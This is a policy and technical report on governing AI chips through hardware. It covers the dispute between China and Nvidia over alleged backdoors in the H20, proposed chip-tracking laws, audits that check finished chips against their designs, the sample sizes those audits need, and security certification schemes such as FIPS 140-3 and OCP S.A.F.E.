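The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20 chip and, according to Fortune (2025), demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. This was true, since Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, but a claim attributed to unnamed experts is not technical evidence of a backdoor.

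Nvidia responded in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips had any of the three and argued that no law should require them. Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but let the US government obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, only one commercial phone included it. Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would likewise give attackers a single target. It rejects the comparison with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

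The Clipper comparison fits an embedded off-switch fairly well, since an outsider would hold a key that overrides the owner. It doesn't fit attestation, because a signed report can't stop the chip or decrypt its data, though it may disclose something the owner would rather keep private. A FlexHEG would resemble the Clipper chip only if someone other than the owner set the rules it enforces.

Nvidia is also right that there is no good secret backdoor, but a law could require a public mechanism. Petrie and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open source so that suspicious governments can examine it. Openness addresses the objection that the mechanism is secret, but does less to address the objection that it makes chips vulnerable to attack, because a public off-switch would still attract attackers.

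Nvidia's customers already have to trust the company not to sign harmful firmware, because secure boot accepts firmware that Nvidia has signed. A hardware mandate might give a government legal power over what Nvidia signs, which is probably what worries foreign buyers most. Nvidia's denial can't resolve that concern, and the company itself recommends "independent validation" of product security.

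### What companies and commentators add

The remaining reasons come mainly from industry and researchers. They may well have influenced lawmakers, but that is an inference.

**Replacing installed chips takes years.** Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all the leading designs. The older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034, or later if companies slowed their purchases of new chips.

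Gomes replies that a law need only cover new chips. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allowed many years for the transition, as did bans on leaded petrol. The comparison works for ordinary buyers, who will replace their chips anyway, but less well for someone trying to avoid the rule, who could stockpile old Herons. Gomes accepts that smuggling and diversion would remain risks and need other controls.

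The delay is also a reason to start soon, because governments can impose hardware rules on the world only while a few friendly countries make nearly all the advanced chips. That advantage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. Both dates are rough, but a slow transition would finish too late under the pessimistic one.

**Foreign customers might buy other chips.** The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could undermine global trust in American chips. DQ India's commentary *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that companies have good commercial reasons to verify location themselves, but that a government mandate would make buyers suspicious. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief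 executive told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

Lawmakers partly acknowledged this concern in the June amendment, which included a waiver for rules that unduly burden American competitiveness. Ansari also offers some theoretical support for it, citing a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development.

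Some companies disagree, and in June 2026 six of them wrote to congressional leaders that the Act would bring more sales and faster export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This is plausible, because officials who can check where chips went may be more willing to approve the next shipment. But both sides are making predictions, and both have commercial interests. China's treatment of the H20 is the nearest thing to evidence, and it supports the pessimists, though China is not a typical customer.

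Nvidia does not object to all monitoring, but it seems to believe that it should decide what its chips report. Huang also told the senators that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

**Very few firms could build safeguards into AI chips.** Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and TSMC dominates their manufacture. Outsiders can't add circuits to a proprietary chip, and they need the designer's signature to install new firmware. Gomes concludes that the main obstacle to hardware governance is getting these companies to adopt it, and that the technology is a lesser problem.

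This explains why voluntary schemes struggle, but it is a weak argument against a mandate. Laws exist partly to make companies do what they wouldn't choose to do, and a handful of designers is easier to supervise than thousands of AI developers. The main difficulty is that outsiders lack information. If Nvidia tells Congress that a function is impossible, hardly anyone outside the company can prove otherwise. Public money for independent prototypes would help, even if Nvidia never used them.

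**Whoever sets the rules gains power.** *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes governing AI agents with licences that the hardware enforces, and argues that authority lies with the key that signs them. The hardware can count operations or running time, but it can't detect whether a computation did any harm. People outside the chip have to decide that, and the chip will enforce the decisions of whoever holds the key.

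Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". One remedy they propose is to require several major states to approve every rule. Ansari points out that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail, and expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a foreign power switch those chips off.

The other proposed remedy is stronger. It uses the hardware only for verification, so that nobody can stop a chip remotely. A government could still punish a buyer whose chips failed to report, but it would have to do so openly, by refusing a licence or going to court, and the buyer could contest either.

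The choice of authoriser for an embedded off-switch would be hard to undo. Petrie's design builds the authoriser's public key into the circuits, so every chip made with that key would need licences from whoever held the matching private key for as long as it ran. A legislature that wanted such a switch would have to decide who should hold the private key, and on what grounds they could refuse a licence, before the factory made the first chip.

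## What can an audit of a chip prove, and what can it miss?

An audit can show that a chip's plans have certain properties, and that the chips opened for inspection match those plans. It can't rule out every kind of hidden function. The best published experiments on finished chips used chips far smaller and simpler than an AI chip.

No single check covers everything that can go wrong between the first line of a chip's design code and its arrival in a data centre. The table lists the checks in the order the Heron would reach them.

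| Check | What the auditor needs | Destroys the chip? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the design code | Source code, and engineers who will answer questions | No | Flaws the reviewer overlooks |
| Formal proof of chosen properties | Source code and an exact statement of each property | No | Every property that nobody stated |
| Review of purchased blocks | Code from each supplier | No | Blocks whose suppliers refuse |
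| Comparison of the layout sent to the factory | The approved file and the file the foundry received | No | What the foundry made from the file |
| Imaging of opened chips | The layout and a supply of chips | Yes | Chips that nobody opened, and parts that look alike |
| Electrical and power comparison | Test patterns and a trusted reference | No | Small changes, and functions that stay dormant during the test |
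| Firmware review | Source code and a way to rebuild the signed version | No | Later versions, and the circuits underneath |
| Attestation in use | The manufacturer's public keys and a list of approved firmware | No | Altered circuits and copied keys |

### Checking the plans

Designers describe a chip's logic in code that looks like a computer program. Software turns this code into a netlist, which lists the chip's cells and their connections, and then into a layout, a map of every shape the foundry will print. A reviewer reading the Heron's code would trace each path by which its secret keys could leave the root of trust, and might find the forgotten test command that reveals them.

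Software can narrow the search. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) lists tools that identify unused circuits or measure how easily a tester can control and observe each signal. Newer AI tools treat the netlist as a graph and look for unusual structures. A flagged circuit may be harmless, such as spare logic or a feature for another product, so someone has to investigate it.

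Formal proof gives much more certainty about a narrower question. The auditor writes a property in mathematical form, for example that no output except a signature depends on the secret key. A program then checks whether the property holds in every state the circuit can reach. Ordinary testing can't do this, because even 100 one-bit storage elements have 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30.

A valid proof shows that a chip has a property, but only under the proof's stated assumptions. Suppose the Heron's engineers prove that the keys never leave the chip, but their proof assumes that test mode is off. The proof would be correct, but the test command would still reveal the keys. "Formally verified" therefore means little in an audit report unless the report lists the properties proved and the assumptions made.

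Designers also buy ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect a chip to its memory. If a supplier delivers a block only in encrypted or finished form, the auditor can only test how it behaves. Passing such tests is weak evidence that the block has no hidden function, because the function might respond to only one 64-bit value, and trying every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. An honest design audit would list the blocks that the auditor could not read.

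Once the auditor has approved the layout, a cryptographic fingerprint of the file can show whether the foundry received the same one. Swapping even one cell would change the fingerprint. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protected file transfer, strict access controls and change logs as the baseline, ahead of any physical inspection. These measures are cheap, but they can't confirm that the finished chip matches the approved design. The foundry adjusts the shapes to suit its equipment before it makes the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, so the mask data legitimately differs from the approved file and has a different fingerprint.

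### Comparing finished chips with their layouts

In the main public experiment on finished chips, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared four chips with their layouts. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team made ten small changes to the design files for each chip, and another searched for them without knowing what or where they were. The first team altered the files because nobody could rewire the finished chips. Comparing a chip with its design files works the same way whichever was altered. Some changes put a working cell where the file showed only filler, and others replaced one working cell with another.

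The searchers milled and etched each chip from the back until the cells were visible, which destroyed the chip. They then took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope, aligned them with the layout and used software to compare the two cell by cell.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
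| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Analysis time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four. Dust caused part of the problem, because a single speck can hide a whole row of cells at that size. The researchers hoped that clean rooms, specialised microscopes and better software would prevent such misses.

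Dorschel and colleagues tested that hope in 2026 by reanalysing the same pictures. They compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells. It also cut false alarms for replacements on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91, but bright flaws in the 65-nanometre pictures caused more than 5,000 false alarms.

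Better software helped a lot but did not solve the problem. The 28-nanometre cell library contains five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have identical via patterns, so an auditor couldn't tell the cells in a pair apart even with a perfect picture of the vias. In four of the five pairs, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other inverts it. The 2023 experiment also replaced cells at random, which made its changes easier to see than carefully chosen ones would be.

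The remedy is to leave look-alike cells out of the design. If the Heron's designer used none of them, a look-alike in a picture would not match the layout at that spot. On the 28-nanometre test design, excluding nine cell types added 0.013 percent to the area and 0.022 percent to the power use. Few other chip security measures add so little, and an auditor could confirm from the design files alone that the cells were left out.

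### From a million cells to an AI chip

The largest chip in the experiment had about 1.5 million cells on roughly one square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 208 billion. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph an H100. Several microscopes could share the work, but smaller features need sharper pictures, which take longer.

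The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the chip. If the Heron has two billion cells and the improved method wrongly flags them at the same rate as on the 28-nanometre chip, 91 in 1.5 million, it would raise about 120,000 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about a working year.

AI can take over some of this work. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that deep learning separates wires, contacts and other structures better than older image processing. Accuracy is still hard to achieve because the pictures vary in quality and the structures are complex. As the title suggests, researchers also lack training pictures, since chip companies rarely let anyone publish them.

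Published research also lags behind chip manufacturing. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, the work of recovering a circuit from a finished device. Only four papers covered chips with fin-shaped transistors, which the industry introduced around 2012, and none covered the newer design that began to replace them around 2022. The reviewers also examined all 30 sets of tools and data published with the papers and could reproduce the key results for only seven.

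An integrity auditor has an easier job than a reverse engineer, because the auditor already has the layout and only needs to find differences. Government and commercial laboratories may also be ahead of the published work. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete comparison of a chip the size of an H100 with its layout, so a regulator can't rely on one.

The layout is a trade secret, so getting access to it is another obstacle. Tech Design Forum's *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* describes a plan by the researcher Tehranipoor to give an outside laboratory the layout under a non-disclosure agreement. Tehranipoor estimated that the whole process would take around 30 hours and hoped to cut it to 10. Neither figure helps much in planning an AI chip audit without the size of the chip it refers to.

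A more realistic audit would image only the most important parts. If the Heron's root of trust occupied one square millimetre, a laboratory might photograph it in days. The certificate would have to state that the laboratory had not examined the other 800 or so square millimetres, or the memory stacks and wiring layer in the same package. An alteration in those areas could, for example, feed the root of trust false information about what the chip is doing.

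### Examining chips without destroying them

X-rays can image a chip's interior in three dimensions without slicing the chip open. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) scanned the wiring of a chip from the 16-nanometre generation and compared it with the layout. When they put a false wiring pattern into the layout as a test, their software found the mismatch.

The difficulty is scanning a large enough area. The researchers needed 60 hours to scan a spot 40 micrometres across at a resolution of 19 nanometres. At that rate, scanning an entire H100 would take more than 4,000 years. They expected better X-ray sources and optics to increase the usable beam 10,000-fold, enough to scan one square millimetre at 50 nanometres in less than 30 hours. Even then, an H100 would take almost three years, and 50 nanometres is too coarse to show its individual transistors.

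The resolution of chip imaging has improved faster than its coverage. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2025) presents images at 4 nanometres, sharp enough to show single transistors, along with faster ways to collect the data. This solves an auditor's problem of resolution but not of coverage, because sharper images of the same area contain far more data.

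"Non-destructive" imaging can still require preparation that leaves a chip unfit to install. For *BeST* (2026), a test of a new way to reconstruct X-ray images, researchers exposed the silicon of a 40-nanometre microcontroller and thinned it from the back before scanning part of it. The scan also needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, writing for NIST, point out that such facilities are hard to access and couldn't fit inside a chip factory. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) finds that the industry still has no great option for fast, in-house, non-destructive imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

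Infrared imaging is much quicker but much less precise. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the engineer Andrew Huang (2023) showed that a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. An automated version images a whole chip in minutes, according to Huang's *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. The pictures show details of about a micrometre, which is enough to count processor cores and memory blocks. This could help the laboratories that check export limits, because they need to know how many processing units a chip has.

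The camera can't see individual wires or recognise an exchanged cell on a modern chip. Andrew Huang therefore combines it with scan chains, test paths that manufacturers build in to find defects. A scan chain alone can miss a deliberate alteration, because the altered chip could produce correct outputs only during tests. But this would require extra logic, which takes up space. On a 22-nanometre chip, the camera's image limits hidden logic to a couple of dozen flip-flops, which store one bit each.

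The combination would require the manufacturer to polish the back of the chip and disclose test patterns that are normally secret. Andrew Huang has in mind small security chips made with older technology, not large processors. Some of the newest factories put power wiring on the back of the chip, which would block much of the view. The method could suit a separate, simpler chip that guards the Heron's keys.

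A laboratory can test every chip in a batch electrically by comparing its power use and timing with those of a trusted reference. Dorschel and colleagues recommend such tests as routine because they are inexpensive and leave the chip intact, but warn that the tests can miss a change with a rare enough trigger. Ordinary differences between chips could also mask two or three altered cells among billions. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection* reserves imaging for a small set of suspect devices, so electrical tests could help choose which chips to open.

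### How many chips must a laboratory open?

If someone altered the layout before the foundry made the masks, every Heron printed from those masks has the same change, and a perfect examination of one chip would reveal it. Sampling matters when only some chips differ, perhaps because the foundry used a second set of masks or someone swapped chips on the way to the buyer.

Suppose a share p of the batch is altered. A randomly chosen chip is sound with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n chips in a sample are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

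chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the chips in a large batch are altered, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, the laboratory has to open n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) chips, rounded up. That is 299 chips if 1 percent are altered and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are altered.

The formula assumes a very large batch. In a shipment of only 4,000 Herons, each chip the laboratory removes noticeably reduces the number left, so the required sample sizes fall to 288 and 2,108. At $30,000 a chip, testing the smaller sample would destroy $8.6 million worth of Herons. Testing the larger one would destroy more than half the shipment, worth $63 million, to look for four altered chips.

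Sampling a whole production run destroys a smaller share of the chips than sampling each shipment, because the number the laboratory must open hardly depends on the size of the batch. Opening 299 chips out of a million would destroy only 0.03 percent of them. But if the altered chips were all 4,000 chips in one shipment, they would make up 0.4 percent of the run, and the laboratory would have to open 748 to have the same chance of finding one. A buyer with particular reason to worry would want a sample from its own shipment.

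**Imperfect tests** need larger samples. If the examination recognises an altered chip with probability s, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n. On the 28-nanometre chip, the original 2023 method found half of the replaced cells. This table uses that rate as a rough value for s:

| Share of chips altered | Sample for 95% with a perfect test | Sample for 95% if the test catches half |
|---|---|---|
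| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A laboratory that opened 299 chips anyway would have a 78 percent chance of finding an alteration in 1 percent of them.

This correction works only if the misses are independent, as they might be when dust covers a cell on one chip but not on the next. If the test misses a change because two cells look identical, it will miss that change on every chip. Then s and the chance of detection are both zero, even if the laboratory opens the entire batch. An audit report should therefore state which kinds of alteration the method can't detect, as well as its average success rate.

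An audit can also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1 percent of sound chips, a sample of 299 from a batch with no bad chips has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The laboratory therefore needs a second, more careful examination before it accuses anyone.

People can also read too much into a clean sample. If a perfect test finds that 288 of the 4,000 Herons are clean, "95 percent confidence" means that if 40 or more of the 4,000 had been altered, a sample of this size would have caught at least one about 95 times in 100. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rest are clean, and 30 altered Herons could easily remain.

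The sample is very unlikely to catch tampering with a single targeted chip. If one Heron in the shipment is altered, the chance that it is among the 288 is 7.2 percent. Asking the laboratory to open the chip the owner is worried about doesn't help, because the examination would destroy that chip. Only non-destructive checks can examine a chip that will later be used, and they are weaker.

### Linking the sample to the chips in use

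All of these calculations require a random sample. If the designer chooses which 299 chips to hand over, the formula doesn't apply to the others. The auditor also has to draw the sample after the last step at which someone could alter or exchange a chip, which probably means after packaging. The US export rule doesn't specify the sample's size, how it must be chosen, or when it must be drawn.

Someone then has to keep the remaining chips from being swapped on their way to the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests registering the main production sites, tracking chips as they are made, and inspecting and continuously monitoring the factories. For a single shipment, seals and a list of serial numbers would be a more modest measure.

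Electronic identity is a stronger link between a chip and the audited batch. The auditor could record the public key of every Heron in the batch before drawing the sample. A signature from a Heron in the rack would then show that its key belongs to the audited batch, but not that its circuits are unaltered or that nobody has copied the key.

Whoever writes a key into a chip at the factory may keep a copy. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* discusses whether an inspection can show that the keys embedded in a chip are trustworthy. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes using physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so that no factory has to supply one. It combines them with open designs and imaging to check that a chip matches its plans. This combination is sensible because the key identifies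 a particular chip and the imaging tests whether chips of that kind are built as claimed. However, the combination still doesn't produce a detailed picture of a working AI chip's circuits.

A chip's firmware is easier to match to the reviewed design than its circuits are. After reading the source code, the reviewer rebuilds the firmware and checks that the result is identical to the version the designer signed. Without this check, the designer could show the reviewer one program and install another. Once the versions are confirmed to match, each Heron's signed reports can show whether it is still running the reviewed firmware.

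The reports are only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record of such hardware "mixed at best". A graduate student broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020 despite its high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The same study found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. A correct audit of the Heron could therefore be out of date within months if someone discovered a new attack, even if the chip had not changed.

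## Are there standards and laboratories fit to audit AI chips?

Laboratories can already test an AI chip's root of trust, using standards that governments accept. There is no agreed standard for auditing a whole AI chip or for checking that a finished chip matches its design. Nvidia's H100 has an official security certificate, but the certificate covers cryptography and took roughly 29 months to obtain.

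### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, including the chips in passports and bank cards. Suppose the Heron's designer wants a certificate under it.

The designer first writes a security target, which defines the product, lists the threats it should resist, describes its security functions and states what the designer assumes about its surroundings. The designer also chooses what to submit for evaluation. It could submit the whole Heron but would probably submit only the root of trust, because the laboratory has to examine everything submitted.

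Regulators need to read the assumptions behind a certificate carefully. A security target may assume that the product sits in a locked room with trustworthy staff, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect a cloud company from hackers. In export control, however, the attacker may be the chip's owner, who controls access to the room. A certificate based on that assumption would not show that the chip is secure against its owner.

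A protection profile is a template, written by governments or industry groups, that sets the threats and minimum security functions that the security target for a type of product must include. Without one, two chips can both hold certificates that cover quite different threats and security functions. Smart-card chips have a widely used profile, which is a useful precedent because a bank has to assume that a thief will have plenty of time to attack a stolen card.

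The designer also chooses an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which determines how closely the laboratory examines the product. At EAL1 the evaluators mostly test the product against its documentation. From EAL4 they also read at least part of the source code or circuit description, and EAL7 requires formal proofs about the design. A plus sign after the level means that the designer added requirements that the level doesn't include. The level doesn't measure how much the product protects. The Heron could reach EAL6 for storing keys safely and still run altered firmware, if its security target didn't include a claim that the chip blocks such firmware.

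The laboratory then checks the documents, repeats some of the designer's tests and tries to break the product's security. At the higher levels, it also visits the chip's development and manufacturing sites. A certifying body, usually a government agency or a company supervised by one, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Because the designer pays the laboratory, this review is the main protection against a lenient evaluation.

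A certificate covers one version of the product. If the designer changes the Heron, it sends the certifying body an analysis of the change. The body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a chip with a major change goes back to the laboratory.

### The European scheme

The EU's version of Common Criteria, EUCC, covers integrated circuits as well as smart cards and network equipment, according to Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). The Heron would therefore qualify in principle.

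EUCC puts less weight on the EAL number. Its main criterion is how thoroughly the laboratory looked for vulnerabilities, on a scale of 1 to 5, according to QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria*. Levels 1 and 2 count as "substantial" assurance and levels 3 to 5 as "high". For each vulnerability, the evaluators calculate the "attack potential" needed to exploit it by scoring the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attack requires. Under the European Commission's regulation, the applicant should document the product's intended use and the risks that come with it.

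A score based on the attacker suits AI chips better than an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), because a regulator mainly needs to know what kind of attacker the chip can withstand. A remote hacker would get a very different score from a state laboratory with an electron microscope and six months to work on the chip.

EUCC certificates last at most five years unless a national authority approves an extension, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *EUCC*. In a December 2025 amendment, the European Commission (2025) defined a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance in the certificate. Such a change should lead to re-evaluation. New firmware that alters how the Heron checks signatures would probably count as a major change. A designer that ships firmware with its driver releases might have to judge whether a change is major several times a year.

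### FIPS 140-3 and the schemes for components

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that encrypts data, signs data or manages keys. The vendor draws a boundary around the module and chooses one of four security levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and basic protections. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave physical evidence, and Levels 3 and 4 require stronger barriers.

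An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the two governments' joint validation programme then reviews the laboratory's report. Testing follows a common set of derived requirements (NIST 2016), so a vendor has less freedom than under Common Criteria to choose what the laboratory checks. This makes a FIPS certificate easier for a law to cite than a Common Criteria certificate, but narrower in what it covers. A laboratory could confirm that the Heron's root of trust uses a sound signature algorithm and handles its keys properly, but it would not check whether a location report is true or whether the chip counts its operations correctly.

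Two other schemes, SESIP and PSA Certified, cover components of connected devices. The industry body GlobalPlatform publishes SESIP, a streamlined form of Common Criteria that lets a device maker reuse the results for a certified component. PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm launched with several security firms in 2019, examines a chip's root of trust. Its lowest level is a questionnaire that a laboratory checks, and the higher levels add test attacks on the software and then on the hardware. Both schemes mainly serve small, cheap processors, and no leading AI chip appears to hold either certificate. Their most useful idea for AI chips is that a designer can have a small component certified separately and build it into many products.

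### Reviews of data-centre devices

The programme closest to AI hardware is the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). The Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre equipment, launched it in 2023. The group's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* expressly includes GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI.

The device's vendor selects an approved reviewer and agrees with them on the scope of the review. The reviewer starts from a model of likely threats and looks for weaknesses, the vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes. Keysight's *Server Component Security for OCP SAFE* identifies 20 assessment areas, including secure boot, firmware updates, attestation and debug functions. A reviewer who examined the debug functions carefully would have a fair chance of finding the Heron's forgotten test command.

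NCC Group, one of the reviewers, describes S.A.F.E. as a framework for reviewing firmware. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, also offers a "Scope 3" review of resistance to physical attack. It covers selected parts of a chip, such as the root of trust and the circuits that hold long-term secrets, and ideally includes reading the design code. This is about as close as any existing service comes to a design audit of an AI chip's security block, but it doesn't include an integrity audit.

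A S.A.F.E. reviewer records what it found and how severe each finding is, but as NCC Group points out, the review has no pass or fail result. A law that required the Heron to "pass" one would therefore also have to set a limit on acceptable findings. The Open Compute Project partly filled this gap in January 2026, when it issued S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for particular kinds of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that S.A.F.E. reviewers can check devices against these requirements.

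The vendor also controls publication. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, only the vendor can submit the short public report, which it may delay or withhold. The full report is confidential. A regulator that relied on published reports might therefore never see the unfavorable ones.

The short report identifies the reviewed firmware by its cryptographic fingerprint, in a signed, machine-readable format, so a data centre could automatically check the fingerprint against the version its Herons report.

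Caliptra could supply the device's side of that check. It is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed to build into larger chips. Microsoft presents it as a complement to S.A.F.E., since Caliptra can identify the firmware on a device and a S.A.F.E. review provides evidence about that firmware's quality. Anyone can read Caliptra's design, which removes much of the secrecy that usually hampers design audits. But an open design doesn't prove that the Heron's designer connected Caliptra properly or that the foundry manufactured it as designed.

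| Scheme | What it examines | Who approves the reviewer | What becomes public | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product against its security target | National accreditation and certifying bodies | Certificate, summary report and usually a version of the security target | Usually five years, for one version |
| EUCC | The same, with more weight on resistance to attack | National accreditation body, plus a national authority for "high" assurance | Certificate, report and security target | At most five years unless extended |
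| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module within a stated boundary | NIST's laboratory accreditation programme | Certificate and security policy | Normally five years |
| SESIP | A component of a connected device | The certifying body | Certificate and security target | Set by the certifying body |
| PSA Certified | A chip's root of trust | The scheme | Certificate | Set by the scheme |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Firmware, and selected hardware under Scope 3 | Open Compute Project | Scope and short report, if the vendor agrees | One firmware version; changes need a follow-up review |

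### Which AI chips have a certificate?

The clearest case is Nvidia's H100, which holds FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446 at Level 2, according to Corsec's announcement *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec is the consultancy that helped Nvidia get the certificate.

The certificate names the whole chip, but the boundary may not enclose all of it. Even if it does, the laboratory tested only the cryptographic functions and the protections around them. It did not audit the thousands of arithmetic units that make up most of the H100, or compare the silicon with Nvidia's layout. Level 2 also requires only that tampering leave evidence, which won't stop an owner who wants to extract the keys.

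The other examples cover parts of a chip, neighbouring products or a trial of the review process:

| Product | Certificate or review | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, an AI chip | FIPS 140-3, Level 2 | Cryptographic module that bears the chip's name | July 2026 |
| AMD Instinct MI300X, an AI chip | Prototype S.A.F.E. audit with a published short report | The device as scoped for the trial; not a certificate | Undated |
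| Nvidia Vera, a server processor | FIPS 140-3, under review | Security controller only | In NIST's process from August 2026 |
| AMD "Genoa", a server processor | FIPS 140-3, Level 1 | Security coprocessor only | Expires January 2030 |
| Nvidia DRIVE OS, software for cars | Common Criteria, EAL4+ | Virtualisation software | February 2026 to February 2031 |

Microsoft's account of S.A.F.E. is the source for the AMD audit, and NIST's *Certificate #4941* is the source for the Genoa entry. A Dutch scheme certified Nvidia's car software, according to *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) from sec-certs, a project that collects certification records. Nvidia therefore has experience with Common Criteria, but there is no sign of such a certificate for any of its AI chips.

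More FIPS certificates for AI chips do not seem imminent. On 28 November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* of modules in laboratory testing showed no Nvidia entry, and the only AMD entry it showed was Versal, a family of programmable chips. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which covers the next stage, showed nothing from either company on 26 November. The lists are not conclusive, because nine entries across the two are undisclosed and vendors don't have to appear on the *IUT List*. The lists include many parts that surround an AI chip in a data centre, such as encrypted drives, network equipment and server controllers.

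The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, but a FIPS certificate covers only the hardware and firmware versions listed in it. An exporter couldn't assume that certificate 5446 applies to the H200s it sends to China.

According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, Vera's security controller was still under review on 6 November but was not among the modules displayed on 26 November. Nvidia may have obtained the certificate or withdrawn the application, or the controller may be one of the undisclosed entries.

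### Cost, time and capacity

The cost of certification is a small obstacle. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost $200,000 or more, including government fees, the laboratory and consultants. At $30,000 a chip, $200,000 would buy about seven Herons and is less than 0.2 percent of the value of the 4,000-chip order.

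The H100 was near the slow end of that range. It had been in laboratory testing since 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. Nvidia must have received its certificate, number 5446, around 28 July 2026, because atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* gives that date for certificate 5445 and Thales TCT announced certificate 5450 the next day. Testing and review took 29 months and ended nearly four years after the first H100s shipped.

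Nvidia now releases a new or improved AI chip about once a year. *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) describes the Vera Rubin platform, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, half a year before the H100 received its certificate. If a designer starts testing a chip on launch day and releases a new one every twelve months, one newer chip will be on sale after 18 months and two after 30. A law that required the certificate before the first sale would hold back each chip for most of its commercial life, unless testing began well before launch.

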